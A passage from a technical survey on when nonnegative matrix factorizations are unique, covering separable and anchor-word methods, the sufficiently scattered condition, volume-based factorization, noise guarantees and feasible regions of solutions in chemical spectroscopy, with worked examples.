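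Another approach is to estimate each atom from several nearly pure points. SPA tends to select points that noise has pushed outwards, so the atoms it returns often lie too far out. Jin and colleagues first project the data onto the best-fitting flat surface, then replace each point by the average of its neighbours and discard isolated points. In simulations with 1,000 points around a triangle, including ten at each corner before noise was added, combining these steps was more accurate than SPA or either step alone. Their theoretical rates depend on the refuted bound, but the simulation results do not. *Matrix Factorization Framework for Community Detection under the Degree-Corrected Block Model* (2026) similarly estimates each atom from several columns to find groups in networks. Because its method is random, the user can run it repeatedly and keep the result with the lowest error.

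### Letting the data be their own dictionary

Convex methods look for all the atoms at once. If the codes are separable, the pure columns of X can rebuild all the others, so X = XS for some n by n matrix S with only r nonzero rows. Minimising the number of nonzero rows directly is hard. Pan and colleagues describe a standard substitute, which minimises the sum of the diagonal entries of S while requiring 0 ≤ Sᵢⱼ ≤ Sᵢᵢ ≤ 1 and a close fit. Column i can then help rebuild other columns only with weights up to Sᵢᵢ, and each Sᵢᵢ adds to the sum being minimised.

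The guarantee for this method does not contain κ². Let g be the smallest distance from an atom to the cone of the others, again measured by adding up absolute differences, and let β < 1 be the largest weight any atom has in a mixed point. If ε < g(1 − β)/20, the method finds the correct number of atoms and places each within ε of its true value. Its disadvantages are that it needs an estimate of the noise level and that S has n² entries, which is a trillion for a million pixels. SPA works with the original matrix instead.

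Pan and colleagues adapt the method to data with several nearly pure points for each atom by minimising the sum of the squared diagonal entries. Two copies of the same atom with weights of ½ each add ¼ + ¼ = ½ to this sum, while one copy alone adds 1, so the solution spreads its weight over all the copies. The user can average them without knowing in advance how many there are. The method compared well with existing ones on synthetic and satellite data.

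The theorem does not capture this benefit, however. With p pure points for each of r atoms, the condition for finding all of them becomes ε < g(1 − β)/(18pr). The threshold falls as the number of pure points rises, even though averaging more points should reduce random noise. Pan and colleagues consider about ten atoms with 100 pure pixels each to be typical of a satellite image, which would make the denominator 18,000. Their bound covers the worst case, in which the noise could push all the copies of an atom in the same direction, so that averaging wouldn't help.

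### Anchor words

In topic models, researchers usually assume that the dictionary W is the separable factor. Column k of W holds the probability of each word in topic k, and an anchor word is a word with nonzero probability in only one topic. For example, "goalkeeper" might be an anchor word for football. Each topic needs only one anchor word, and most documents about the topic can omit it.

In principle, one could run SPA on the rows of the word-by-document matrix, because an anchor's row is a multiple of its topic's row in H. But a short document contains only a tiny sample of the words it might have used, so these rows are very noisy. Fu and colleagues explain that counts of word pairs are more reliable, since they add up evidence from all the documents. Let Qᵢⱼ be the probability that two words drawn from a random document are word i and then word j. Given the document's topic proportions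 h, the two draws are independent, with probabilities (Wh)ᵢ and (Wh)ⱼ. Averaging over documents gives

Q = WAWᵀ,

where A is the average of hhᵀ and records how often topics occur together. When estimating Q, one must count pairs of different positions in the document. Otherwise each word also pairs with itself, which inflates the diagonal.

Now divide each row of Q by its sum. Row i becomes the distribution of the second word when the first is word i. Let Cᵢₖ be the probability that the first word came from topic k, given that it is word i. Once the topic of the first word is known, the word itself tells us nothing more about the second, so

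row i = Σₖ Cᵢₖ × (distribution of the second word when the first comes from topic k).

For an anchor of topic k, Cᵢₖ = 1 and the other weights are zero, so its row is the kth distribution in this sum. Every other row is a weighted average of the anchors' rows. If the topics are linearly independent and A is invertible, the anchors are the corners of the set of normalised rows, and a method such as SPA can find them.

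Arora, Ge and Moitra introduced this approach to topic models in 2012, in *Learning Topic Models*. They recovered the topics by inverting a matrix, which is sensitive to noise and can give negative probabilities. In *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2013), Arora, Ge, Halpern and colleagues replaced the inversion with two simpler steps. For each word, they find the nonnegative weights Cᵢₖ, summing to one, that bring the average of the anchor rows as close as possible to the word's own row, for example by least squares. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of a topic given a word into the probability of a word given a topic:

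Wᵢₖ = Cᵢₖ p(i) / Σⱼ Cⱼₖ p(j),

where p(i) is the overall frequency of word i.

A vocabulary of three words shows the whole calculation. Let politics use "senate" and "win" with probability ½ each, and let football use "goalkeeper" with probability ¼ and "win" with probability ¾. Each topic supplies half of all words, and the second word comes from the same topic as the first with probability 0.6. With the words in the order senate, goalkeeper, win, the normalised rows are

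- senate: (0.30, 0.10, 0.60)
- goalkeeper: (0.20, 0.15, 0.65)
- win: (0.24, 0.13, 0.63)

The row for "win" is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so 40 percent of its uses come from politics. Since "win" makes up 0.625 of all words and half of all words come from politics, the probability of "win" within politics is 0.4 × 0.625 / 0.5 = ½, which is correct.

The 2013 algorithm finds the anchors with a variant of SPA that Barbarino and Gillis describe. After selecting the first point, this variant moves the origin there instead of projecting. Once it has r points, it goes through them in turn, replacing each with whichever point makes the volume of the hull largest. This takes about r times as long as SPA. In Barbarino and Gillis's midpoint test, the variant tolerated noise up to 0.26, more than plain SPA but less than running SPA twice.

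### How much text it takes

The two topics in the example are very different, but their corners are only 0.12 apart because documents often mix the topics, so the estimates of the rows must be accurate. If N pairs begin with a given word and each pair comes from a different document, the expected squared error of that word's row is (1 − Σqⱼ²)/N, where the qⱼ are the true entries. For a typical error of 0.01 in the row for "senate", N must be about 5,400. Since "senate" makes up a quarter of all words, that takes about 21,600 documents. An equally informative anchor that made up one word in 10,000 would need about 54 million documents. Longer documents provide more pairs, but pairs from the same document are not independent.

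Combining this with the bound of Gillis and Vavasis gives a rough sample size for SPA. If every candidate word has frequency at least p, the noise in M documents is of order 1/√(Mp), up to a logarithmic factor for checking many words at once. Finding the corners to within η then takes on the order of κ⁴/(pη²) documents, where κ now measures the conditioning of the corners. Arora, Ge and Moitra proved a similar guarantee in 2012, in which the number of documents grows polynomially with the number of topics and the rarity of the anchors, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. In practice, the rows of rare words are so noisy that they can land outside the true hull and look like corners, so users exclude words below some minimum frequency from the search.

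In experiments on real text, an algorithm by Arora, Ge, Halpern and colleagues produced topics comparable to those from the best sampling methods for fitting topic models, and ran orders of magnitude faster.

### Do real topics have anchors?

Arora and colleagues (2011) call separability a fairly benign assumption. They report, crediting the topic-model researcher David Blei, that topics fitted with latent Dirichlet allocation usually satisfy it. This is evidence more about fitted models than about language. Latent Dirichlet allocation is often used with a prior that favours topics in which only a few words are common, and that prior makes anchors more likely whatever the text.

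Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama give a mathematical argument in *Most Large Topic Models Are Approximately Separable* (2015). They assume each topic is drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. If the vocabulary grows sufficiently faster than the number of topics, the chance that every topic has a word nearly exclusive to it approaches one.

A simpler model shows why, and how strongly the result depends on sparsity. Suppose each of V words has a non-negligible probability in each of r topics with chance u, independently. A word is then an anchor for a particular topic with chance q = u(1 − u)^(r−1), and the expected number of topics without an anchor is r(1 − q)^V. For 100 topics and 10,000 words, u = 0.01 gives about 37 anchors per topic and almost no chance that any topic lacks one. At u = 0.05, there are only about three anchors per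 topic, and on average four or five topics have none. Increasing the vocabulary to 50,000 words again leaves almost no chance that any topic lacks an anchor.

The weak point of both calculations is that they assume independence, whereas real topics are related and share vocabulary. A broad topic such as sport may have no word of its own, because each of its words also appears in football or tennis. Adding more words does not help if they are shared in the same way.

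In their 2013 paper, Arora, Ge, Halpern and colleagues found direct evidence that fitted topics can lack anchors. They fitted topics to *New York Times* articles and generated artificial documents from them, so the right answer was known. The 2012 recovery method still made errors when it had the exact word-pair probabilities, as if from unlimited text. Those errors disappeared when they gave every topic an artificial anchor, so the missing anchors had caused them. The least-squares method was much less sensitive to missing anchors. Pan and colleagues likewise observe that real data points in documents and satellite images rarely match a pure source exactly.

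When one topic lacks an anchor, the algorithm can get a different topic wrong. If the football topic above is changed to "senate" 0.1, "goalkeeper" 0.25 and "win" 0.65, politics no longer has an anchor, because football now uses both of its words. The corners are still "senate" and "goalkeeper", so the algorithm treats "senate" as pure. It recovers politics correctly, but returns football as (0, 0.3125, 0.6875). This is the true football topic minus 0.2 times the politics topic, divided by 0.8 so that it sums to one. The subtraction removes all of "senate" and some of "win". This wrong model reproduces every word-pair probability exactly, so collecting more text can't reveal the mistake. The same exchange between atoms was possible when one atom's support lay inside another's.

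### Topics without anchors

Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos showed in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) that anchors are not necessary. Their method is AnchorFree, which appeared in the earlier comparison on news articles. It factors Q as WAWᵀ, where W contains nonnegative topics that each sum to one. Among all such factorizations, it chooses the one that minimizes |det A|.

Replacing W by WB and A by B⁻¹A(B⁻¹)ᵀ leaves Q unchanged and divides the determinant of A by (det B)². Minimizing the determinant therefore means maximizing |det B|, which spreads the topics as far apart as nonnegativity allows. The columns of B sum to one because the old and new topics do. If every topic has an anchor, the anchor rows of WB are positive multiples of the rows of B, so B has no negative entries. Its columns then have length at most one, so |det B| is at most one, with equality only if B is a permutation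 matrix. The true topics are therefore the only solution, up to order.

Anchors are one way to force this conclusion, but the theorem of Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos needs only that the rows of W spread widely enough, in the sense of the sufficiently scattered condition. The dictionary in Laurberg and colleagues' 6 by 6 example, with α = 0.3, meets this condition. Read as three topics over six words, it has no anchors, because every word belongs to two topics, yet the topics are identifiable. (Subset-separability, another relaxation, uses faces of the hull instead of pure points to locate the atoms.)

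AnchorFree fails on the altered football topic, though. The wrong model's determinant is 0.64 times the true model's, so the method selects the wrong model. Removing the anchor assumption is not enough to recover the true topics when one topic uses every word of another.

AnchorFree requires one eigendecomposition and a few small linear programs. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos tested it on two collections of news stories, TDT2 and Reuters-21578, and found that it compared favourably with anchor-based methods on topic coherence, overlap between topics and the accuracy of document clustering. These results suggest that its topics are more useful, but they can't show directly that it recovered the true topics, because no one knows the true topics of a news archive.

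## How far can the data fall short of pure examples?

If the codes are separable, their conical hull is the whole nonnegative orthant. Codes that do not reach the corners can still identify the atoms if they spread widely enough, and the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) specifies how widely. The SSC uses the round cone C from Donoho and Stodden's lemma, but compares the cone with the codes instead of the data.

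### The two parts of the condition

Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, define the condition for a nonnegative matrix H with r rows:

1. cone(H) contains C = {x : 1ᵀx ≥ √(r−1) ‖x‖}.
2. The dual of cone(H) meets the boundary of C*, where 1ᵀx = ‖x‖, only along the coordinate axes.

In the triangle picture, the dots are now the codes, and the first part requires their hull to cover the inscribed circle. The circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, so the hull must reach every side, which requires some dots to lie on each one. A dot on a side is a code with a zero. In general, each atom must be absent from at least r − 1 data points.

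Under the second part of the condition, the sides of the triangle are the only lines that touch the circle and have every dot on one side. Fu and colleagues describe this as requiring the hull to be slightly larger than the circle. There are several versions of this requirement, which differ only in detail.

With four atoms, the circle becomes a ball that covers about 30 percent of a tetrahedron, and with ten atoms it covers only 0.06 percent of the corresponding simplex. The codes can therefore leave most of the space near the corners empty. They still need zeros, because the ball touches every facet for any number of atoms. With two atoms, C is the whole orthant, so the SSC is the same as separability.

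### When both factors are scattered

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014) proved the main uniqueness theorem for ordinary NMF. If r equals the rank of X, and both H and Wᵀ satisfy the SSC, the NMF is essentially unique.

The proof starts from another factorization of X. Because r is the rank of X, its factors must be WB and AH, where A = B⁻¹.

1. Each row of A lies in the dual of the cone spanned by the codes, and each column of B in the dual of the cone spanned by the rows of W. By the first part of the SSC, both duals lie inside C*. The length of each of these vectors is therefore at most the sum of its entries.
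2. Let uᵢ be the sum of row i of A and vᵢ the sum of column i of B. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a matrix is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, or of its columns. So |det A| ≤ u₁⋯uᵣ and |det B| ≤ v₁⋯vᵣ. As the two determinants multiply to 1, the product of all the numbers uᵢvᵢ is at least 1.
3. The sum of the numbers uᵢvᵢ is 1ᵀBA1 = 1ᵀ1 = r, so their average is 1. The product of positive numbers with average 1 is at most 1.
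4. All these inequalities must then be equalities. Each row of A has a length equal to its sum, and by the second part of the SSC it is a multiple of a coordinate vector. A therefore only reorders and rescales the atoms.

### A hexagon in a triangle

Suppose there are three atoms and six data points, whose codes are the permutations of (a, 1−a, 0) with a between ½ and 1. Each data point mixes two atoms, and a is the larger share. In the triangle whose corners represent the atoms, two data points lie on each side. Their convex hull is the hexagon left after cutting off the triangle's corners, where a coordinate exceeds a.

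The circle has centre (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and passes through the midpoint (½, ½, 0), so its radius is 1/√6. Moving this distance from the centre towards the corner (1, 0, 0) leads to (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), the point on the circle with the largest first coordinate. By symmetry, the largest second and third coordinates on the circle are also ⅔, so the circle fits inside the hexagon only if a ≥ ⅔.

At a = ⅔ the hexagon is regular and the circle touches all six of its sides. Extending the three sides that cut off the corners produces a second triangle, the first one rotated by 180 degrees. This triangle also contains all the dots, and it has corners such as (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). Relative to this triangle's corners, the code (h₁, h₂, h₃) becomes (⅔−h₁, ⅔−h₂, ⅔−h₃), so (⅔, ⅓, 0) becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔). The rival factorization uses the same six codes but assigns them to different data points.

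At a = ⅔, the first part of the SSC holds but the second fails. The vector (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) has length 1, entries that sum to 1, and a nonnegative inner product with every code, but it does not lie on an axis. Both parts hold when a exceeds ⅔.

This explains the threshold in the 6 by 6 example of Laurberg and colleagues. Their codes are multiples of these, with α = (1−a)/a, so α < ½ is equivalent to a > ⅔. Their W is the transpose of H, so either both factors meet the condition or neither does.

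The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for an NMF to be unique. If each atom has a private row in W, like the private pixels of Donoho and Stodden, any rival triangle must stay inside the original. Two separate dots on each side keep the sides from moving inwards, so the NMF is unique for every a above ½, even though the codes fail the SSC when a is between ½ and ⅔.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, extend the hexagon to r atoms. They assume that for every ordered pair of atoms, some data point mixes only those two, with a share of at least a for the first, where a > ½. The largest coordinate on the inscribed ball is 2/r, so the codes are sufficiently scattered if a > 2/r. This threshold is ⅔ for three atoms and at most ½ for four or more, where any unequal mixture is therefore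 enough. With four atoms and a = ½ exactly, the codes are the corners of an octahedron, which fits inside two different tetrahedra. The assumption requires r(r−1) suitable data points, or 9,900 for 100 atoms. Lin and colleagues left open what happens when every data point mixes three or more atoms.

### The smallest simplex around the data

The theorem for two scattered factors requires the atoms to be nonnegative and the dictionary to contain zeros, which the dense spectra of remote sensing don't have. Minimum-volume factorization, which Craig proposed for remote sensing in 1994, avoids both restrictions. It finds the smallest simplex (the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in any number of dimensions) that encloses the data, and takes its corners as the atoms. Lin and colleagues note that the intuition had appeared earlier in mathematical geology.

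In the form that Fu and colleagues give, the method minimises

det(WᵀW), subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0 and 1ᵀH = 1ᵀ.

The square root of det(WᵀW), divided by r!, is the volume of the shape whose corners are the atoms and the origin. The last constraint makes each code sum to one. Without it, one could shrink the volume towards zero by making the atoms shorter and the codes larger.

Craig's idea worked well in simulations, even without pure pixels, but for two decades no one had proved why. In 2015, groups led by Fu and by Lin each published a proof. If W has linearly independent columns, and the codes sum to one and satisfy the SSC, then every minimiser has the true atoms, up to order. The atoms may have negative entries and need not contain zeros. The particular atoms don't matter because, as Lin and colleagues show, W multiplies the volumes of all competing simplices by the same factor. The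 true simplex is therefore the smallest around the data exactly when the standard simplex is the smallest around the codes.

The proof uses the same inequalities as before. Let AH be the codes of a rival. They also sum to one, so 1ᵀAh = 1ᵀh for every true code h. As the true codes span the whole space, 1ᵀA = 1ᵀ, and all the entries of A together sum to r. The row sums of A thus average 1, which gives

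|det A| ≤ u₁⋯uᵣ ≤ 1.

The rival dictionary is WA⁻¹, and its value of det(WᵀW) is the true value divided by (det A)². That quotient can't be smaller than the true value, and by the second part of the SSC it equals the true value only if A is a permutation. The constraint on the sums of the codes replaces the assumption that the rows of W are scattered.

In the hexagon example, the threshold of ⅔ is exact for this method if the entries of W may have any sign. The rotated triangle has (3a−1)² times the area of the true one, so the two areas are equal at a = ⅔. At a = 0.6 the rotated triangle has 64 percent of the true one's area, so minimising the volume gives the wrong atoms even though the data contain no noise.

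Heavily mixed data never give a unique factorization. Lin and colleagues prove that with three or more atoms, uniqueness requires at least one code longer than 1/√(r−1), where r is the number of atoms. Otherwise all the codes lie in the inscribed ball, and a simplex around the ball can rotate without changing its volume. These conditions depend only on the codes, whereas the condition in *Convex Efficient Coding* also involves the dictionary.

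### Which sums to fix

The codes for a satellite image naturally sum to one because they are proportions of the ground in a pixel. For other data, rescaling the data points can make the codes sum to one, but this does not work in general when the atoms have mixed signs.

In 2017, Fu and colleagues therefore proposed fixing the sum of each row of H, which is the total amount of one atom in the data. Any factorization can meet this constraint, because rescaling an atom rescales its row. They proved that if H satisfies the SSC, minimizing det(WᵀW) again recovers the atoms, whatever the signs of their entries.

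Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026) warn in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that this normalisation often destroys identifiability when some atoms are much more common than others. This happens because rescaling the rows of H changes the shape of its cone, and the proof requires the SSC to hold for the rescaled codes.

For example, in the hexagon with a = 0.75, adding six more copies of each of the two data points with the most weight on the first atom leaves cone(H) unchanged, but the rows of H now sum to 11, 3.5 and 3.5. We can then replace the first row h₁ with 3h₂ + 3h₃ − h₁, which has no negative entry and sums to 10. Once each row is divided by its sum, this replacement changes the coefficient of h₁ from 1/11 to −1/10. That multiplies det(WᵀW) by (10/11)², or about 0.83, so the true atoms no longer have the smallest volume. If the method instead requires each code to sum to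 one, the copies make no difference and it recovers the atoms.

### Maximising the volume of the codes

Vu Thanh and Gillis study the reverse problem of maximising det(HHᵀ) under the same constraints, with each code summing to one. For exact factorizations with independent atoms, the two problems are equivalent because changing W to WB multiplies det(WᵀW) by (det B)² and divides det(HHᵀ) by the same number. The maximum-volume factorization is therefore unique under the same condition, the SSC with r equal to the rank of X.

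With noisy data, users minimise the fitting error plus a volume penalty, and the two versions then behave differently. A strong penalty on the volume of W shrinks the atoms, starting with those that matter least to the fit. In the Samson image, which shows water, soil and trees, water reflects little light. The minimum-volume method gave water's spectrum 24 zeros, and 36 when the penalty was 50 times stronger, although water does not absorb all the light at any wavelength. In the Moffett image, a strong penalty reduced one atom to zero.

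A strong reward for the volume of H instead makes the codes sparser. In the limit, each data point uses a single atom, and the data points are divided among the atoms as evenly as possible. This can also be wrong. In the Samson image, the maximum-volume method assigned dark pixels in shadow to water, and its strongest setting removed real mixtures of soil and trees. Vu Thanh and Gillis propose a normalised version that allows the data points to be divided unevenly among the atoms.

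### Noise

The SSC alone does not guarantee any minimum tolerance to noise. In the hexagon example, let the data be the codes themselves, so W is the identity. Noise can push the dots out past the sides of the true triangle and in from the sides of the rotated one. Moving each dot by (3a−2)/√6 is enough to make the two areas equal. This distance is 0.16 for a = 0.8 and 0.016 for a = 0.68, and it falls to zero as a approaches ⅔.

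A guarantee against noise therefore needs codes that cover more than the inscribed ball. The expanded condition requires cone(H) to contain

Cₚ = {x ≥ 0 : 1ᵀx ≥ p‖x‖}

for some p between 1 and √(r−1). A smaller p means a wider cone. At p = √(r−1) it is the round cone C, and at p = 1 it is the whole orthant, so the codes must be separable. For three or more atoms, the SSC holds exactly when the expanded condition holds for some p below √(r−1).

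*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proved the first general noise guarantee for the method. It makes four assumptions:

- The true codes sum to one.
- They satisfy the expanded condition with p < √(r−1), or with p = 1 if there are only two atoms.
- The atoms are linearly independent, with smallest singular value σ > 0.
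- Noise moves each data point by at most ε.

The method minimises det(WᵀW) among factorizations whose codes sum to one and that fit each data point to within ε. Let q = √(r−p²), which falls to 1 as p rises to √(r−1). For some constants c and K, if

ε ≤ c (min{q, √2} − 1)² σq² / (r^4.5 p²),

then the error in each atom, after matching their order, is at most

K‖W‖ √( ε r^3.5 p² / (σq² min{q²−1, 1}) ),

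where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

The permitted noise shrinks to zero as p approaches √(r−1), as we would expect from the hexagon. The error bound grows with the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 improves the bound only tenfold. The powers of r are also large, with r^4.5 reaching about 32,000 for ten atoms. The paper leaves open whether these bounds can be improved.

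A second theorem covers codes that are nearly separable, with p ≤ 1 + c/r for some constant c. The error is then at most a constant times ‖W‖(r^1.5 ε/σ + r(p−1)). The first term is proportional to the noise, but the second remains even when the noise is tiny.

### Checking the condition

To check the SSC, one can look for a vector that violates it. Gillis and Luce first test whether cone(H) contains the r points where C touches the facets. This takes only linear programs, and a matrix that fails can't satisfy the SSC. For a matrix that passes, they consider the problem

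maximise ‖x‖, subject to 1ᵀx = 1 and Hᵀx ≥ 0.

The constraints describe the slice of the dual of cone(H) where the entries sum to one. The coordinate vectors are in this slice and have length 1. The SSC holds exactly when every other vector in the slice is shorter than 1. The hexagon with a = 0.6 passes the first test because the midpoints of the triangle's sides lie in the hull. But the vector (−0.5, 0.75, 0.75) is in the slice and has length 1.17, so the codes fail the SSC.

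Maximising a length over a shape with flat sides is hard because every corner may be a separate local maximum, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of atoms. The general problem is NP-hard, and so is checking the SSC.

Gillis and Luce use the optimisation solver Gurobi, which repeatedly divides the space of possible vectors into smaller boxes. In each box it replaces products of variables with linear bounds, and it discards the box if these bounds rule out a long enough vector. The solver needs initial limits on every variable, and Gillis and Luce prove that searching between −1 and 1 is enough. The search can stop as soon as it finds a vector longer than 1.

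They tested the method on random codes with a fixed number of nonzero entries. With up to ten atoms and ten times as many codes as atoms, the average time was at most 6.3 seconds. With 20 atoms and 200 codes, most runs reached the five-minute limit when each code had between 4 and 14 nonzero entries. A run that reaches the limit without finding a violation is encouraging but doesn't prove that the SSC holds. The quick test alone can pass matrices that fail the SSC, as it did for 7 of 20 matrices with eight atoms, 40 codes and four nonzero entries per code.

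Gillis and Luce also checked the codes that minimum-volume NMF found in five satellite and aerial images, using three to seven atoms per image. The codes for Jasper Ridge, Urban and San Diego airport satisfied the SSC. Those for Terrain passed only the quick test, and those for Samson failed it. Each check took at most 14 seconds. For the three images that satisfied the SSC, the fitted W and H are the only minimum-volume factorization of their product WH. This uniqueness doesn't show that the atoms are the materials on the ground, because the fit could be wrong in other ways.

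### Linearly independent atoms

All these guarantees assume that the atoms are linearly independent. The proofs rely on this in their first step, which relates any two dictionaries by a matrix B. If r exceeds the rank of X, such a matrix may not exist.

The volume criterion cannot identify dependent atoms, because their det(WᵀW) is zero and every dependent dictionary that fits the data attains the minimum. Some researchers minimise det(WᵀW + δI) for a small δ > 0, but according to the 2025 robustness paper, no one has proved that this recovers the atoms. The quantity det(HHᵀ) can be positive even when the atoms are dependent, but the uniqueness theorem for maximising it also assumes that r is the rank of X.

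Data with m dimensions can have at most m linearly independent atoms. If the codes sum to one, appending a constant coordinate to every data point can allow one more, which is why a triangle in the plane can have three identifiable corners. These theorems do not apply to more than m + 1 atoms, however widely the codes are scattered.

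## What can be known when many factorizations fit?

If the codes are not spread widely enough, many exact NMFs may fit the same data, but those factorizations can still have much in common. Analytical chemists have studied these shared features since 1971. A chemist shines light through a reacting mixture at intervals and records its spectrum, which shows how strongly the mixture absorbs each wavelength. By the Lambert–Beer law, each measured spectrum is the sum of the pure substances' spectra, weighted by their concentrations. The measured spectra are the columns of X, the pure spectra are the atoms, and each row of H is one substance's concentration over time.

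Spectra and concentrations cannot be negative, but this constraint usually still allows a range of factorizations. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, although the matrix B that relates one factorization to another need not be a rotation. A pure spectrum is feasible if it is an atom in at least one exact NMF, and the feasible region is the set of all such spectra. Concentrations have their own feasible region. The number of substances r is assumed to equal the rank of X.

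### Two substances

Lawton and Sylvestre described the feasible region for two substances in 1971. Neymeyr, Golshan and colleagues, in *Does the signal contribution function attain its extrema on the boundary*, derive it from the singular value decomposition, which writes all the data as combinations of two orthogonal vectors, u₁ and u₂. Unless the data split into unrelated blocks, we can take every entry of u₁ to be positive. Every nonnegative spectrum built from the two vectors then contains a positive amount of u₁, so apart from its scale it equals u₁ + tu₂ and is described by the single number t.

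For example, suppose a chemist measures three wavelengths at three times and obtains

X = [[7,8,9], [2,4,6], [10,8,6]].

The decomposition gives u₁ = ⅓(2,1,2) and u₂ = ⅓(1,2,−2), so every candidate spectrum is a multiple of (2+t, 1+2t, 2−2t). The measured spectra have t = −¼, 0 and ¼.

A candidate has no negative entry if t lies between −½ and 1. The concentrations are nonnegative if the measured spectra all lie between the two pure ones. One substance, A, must therefore have t between −½ and −¼, and the other, B, between ¼ and 1. Any value from the first interval works with any value from the second. The table gives the resulting ranges, as percentages of each substance's total absorption.

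| Wavelength | Substance A | Substance B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33–37 | 43–50 |
| Second | 0–11 | 29–50 |
| Third | 53–67 | 0–29 |

These ranges, called feasible bands, show that B absorbs relatively more of the second wavelength than A does, but not whether A absorbs it at all.

The concentrations also have bands. If B's spectrum has t = β, then A's concentrations at the three times are in the ratio β+¼ to β to β−¼. For β = 1 this is 5:4:3, and for β = ¼ it is 2:1:0. So in every solution A's concentration falls by at least 40 percent from the first time to the last. The ratio depends on B's spectrum but not on A's, so outside knowledge of B's spectrum alone would determine it.

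### Three substances

With three substances, a spectrum can be scaled to the form u₁ + xu₂ + yu₃, so it is a point (x, y) in the plane. Borgen and Kowalski worked out the geometry in 1985. Each wavelength gives a straight line with negative absorption on one side, and together these lines bound an outer polygon. The inner polygon is the convex hull of the measured spectra. An exact NMF is a triangle that contains the inner polygon and lies inside the outer one, like the nested cones seen earlier. Its corners are the pure spectra, and each side corresponds to the concentration profile of the substance at the opposite corner.

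Whether a point P can be a corner depends on the two lines from P that just touch the inner polygon, each extended to the edge of the outer polygon. If the segment between their endpoints does not cut through the inner polygon, P and the endpoints form a valid triangle. If it does, no valid triangle has a corner at P. If one did, trimming it along the two lines and then extending it to the endpoints would give a valid triangle with corners at P and the endpoints, which the cut rules out.

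For example, four mixtures with the spectra (7,3,7,3), (7,3,3,7), (3,7,7,3) and (3,7,3,7) have rank 3, and every candidate spectrum is a multiple of (1+x, 1−x, 1+y, 1−y). The outer polygon is the square with corners (±1, ±1), and the inner polygon is the square with corners (±0.4, ±0.4). From P = (0, 1), the lines touching the inner square end at (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The segment between these endpoints passes just below the inner square, so P is feasible, and the corresponding pure spectra are (1,1,2,0), (2,0,0.5,1.5) and (0,2,0.5,1.5). From (0, 0.9), the lines end at y = −0.35 and the segment cuts the inner square, so that point is not feasible.

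The feasible region here is a ring along the edge of the outer square. Any point in it could be the spectrum of any of the three substances, so the substances don't have separate bands. In other data the region splits into separate pieces. Even then, unlike with two substances, the corners can't always be chosen independently, because moving one can change where the others can go.

In *Analytical enclosure of the set of solutions*, Andersons, Sawall and Neymeyr credit Rajkó and István with an algorithm that gives exact formulas for each piece of the boundary. The algorithm was published twenty years after Borgen and Kowalski's paper.

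### Computing regions and bands

One widely used approach is to find the solutions in which a given substance accounts for the largest and smallest shares of the total signal. Neymeyr and colleagues prove that with two substances these solutions lie at the ends of the two intervals, so their profiles bound the whole band. For three substances, they construct a model reaction in which one of the largest-share solutions lies in the interior of the feasible region, so the two extreme solutions for a substance may miss part of its band. Other methods find the largest and smallest feasible values at each wavelength, or trace the boundary of the region numerically.

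A more recent approach is to sample many factorizations. *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands* (Sawall, Andersons and colleagues, 2025) extends an algorithm by Laursen and Hobolth to noisy data. Each step picks two atoms and replaces the first, wᵢ, with (1−λ)wᵢ + λwⱼ. λ can rise above zero, moving wᵢ towards wⱼ, until some concentration of substance j reaches zero, and can fall below zero, moving wᵢ away from wⱼ, until some entry of the spectrum reaches zero. The algorithm records the profiles at both limits, chooses a random λ between those limits, usually near one end, and continues from the new factorization.

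Sawall, Andersons and colleagues tested this on infrared spectra of a rhodium compound turning into two larger clusters, with 208 spectra measured at 1,453 wavenumbers. Although the data contain little noise, the leading singular vectors give no exactly nonnegative factorization with three substances. Subtracting the background had left small negative values, so the polygons no longer fitted inside each other. The researchers therefore allowed each profile to dip below zero by up to 1 percent of its maximum. The sampling algorithm then produced 9,000 candidate spectra for each substance in 13.9 seconds, while a boundary-tracing method took 9.2 seconds. But in a second experiment, with four substances, sampling took 22.8 seconds and a boundary-tracing method took 27.8 minutes.

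The computed region depends on the tolerance. Sawall, Kubis and colleagues, in *Handling experimental data in FACPACK* (2026), propose estimating the tolerance from the noise in the data. On the same rhodium spectra, the region computed with the estimated tolerance contained only two of the three reference spectra, so they multiplied the tolerance for spectra by four. In another data set, a poorly corrected baseline gave the chemically plausible spectra broad negative stretches. The negative values cancelled in the product WH, so the data looked almost entirely nonnegative, but the computed region excluded the plausible solution. A feasible region can therefore exclude the true factorization if the model or the tolerance is wrong.

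### Adding outside knowledge

Chemists often know something about a reaction before they factor the data. In the example with substances A and B, suppose they know that B is absent when the first spectrum is measured. That spectrum is then a multiple of A's spectrum, so A's interval shrinks to the single value t = −¼, while B's interval stays the same. With more substances, if one is absent during some window of time, the spectra of the others must be able to fit the data from that window without it.

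Knowing one substance's spectrum restricts the concentrations of the others. If B's spectrum has t = 1, A's concentrations must be in the ratio 5:4:3. Sawall and Neymeyr, in *On the area of feasible solutions and its reduction*, apply the general version of this result, which they call the complementarity theorem. With three substances, a known spectrum fixes one corner of the triangle. The concentration profiles of the other two substances correspond to the sides that pass through this corner, so their feasible region shrinks from an area to part of a line. With four substances, the region shrinks from a volume to part of a plane. They demonstrate this on three substances from a rhodium-catalysed reaction, where each feasible spectrum for one substance gives a different line of possible concentration profiles for the others.

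A separately measured spectrum also contains noise, which makes the line's position uncertain. Sawall, Kubis and colleagues tested this by perturbing each pure rhodium spectrum 500 times. The lines moved most for spectra near the plane's origin, which represents u₁, the main pattern shared by the mixtures. A known spectrum is therefore less informative if it closely resembles that pattern.

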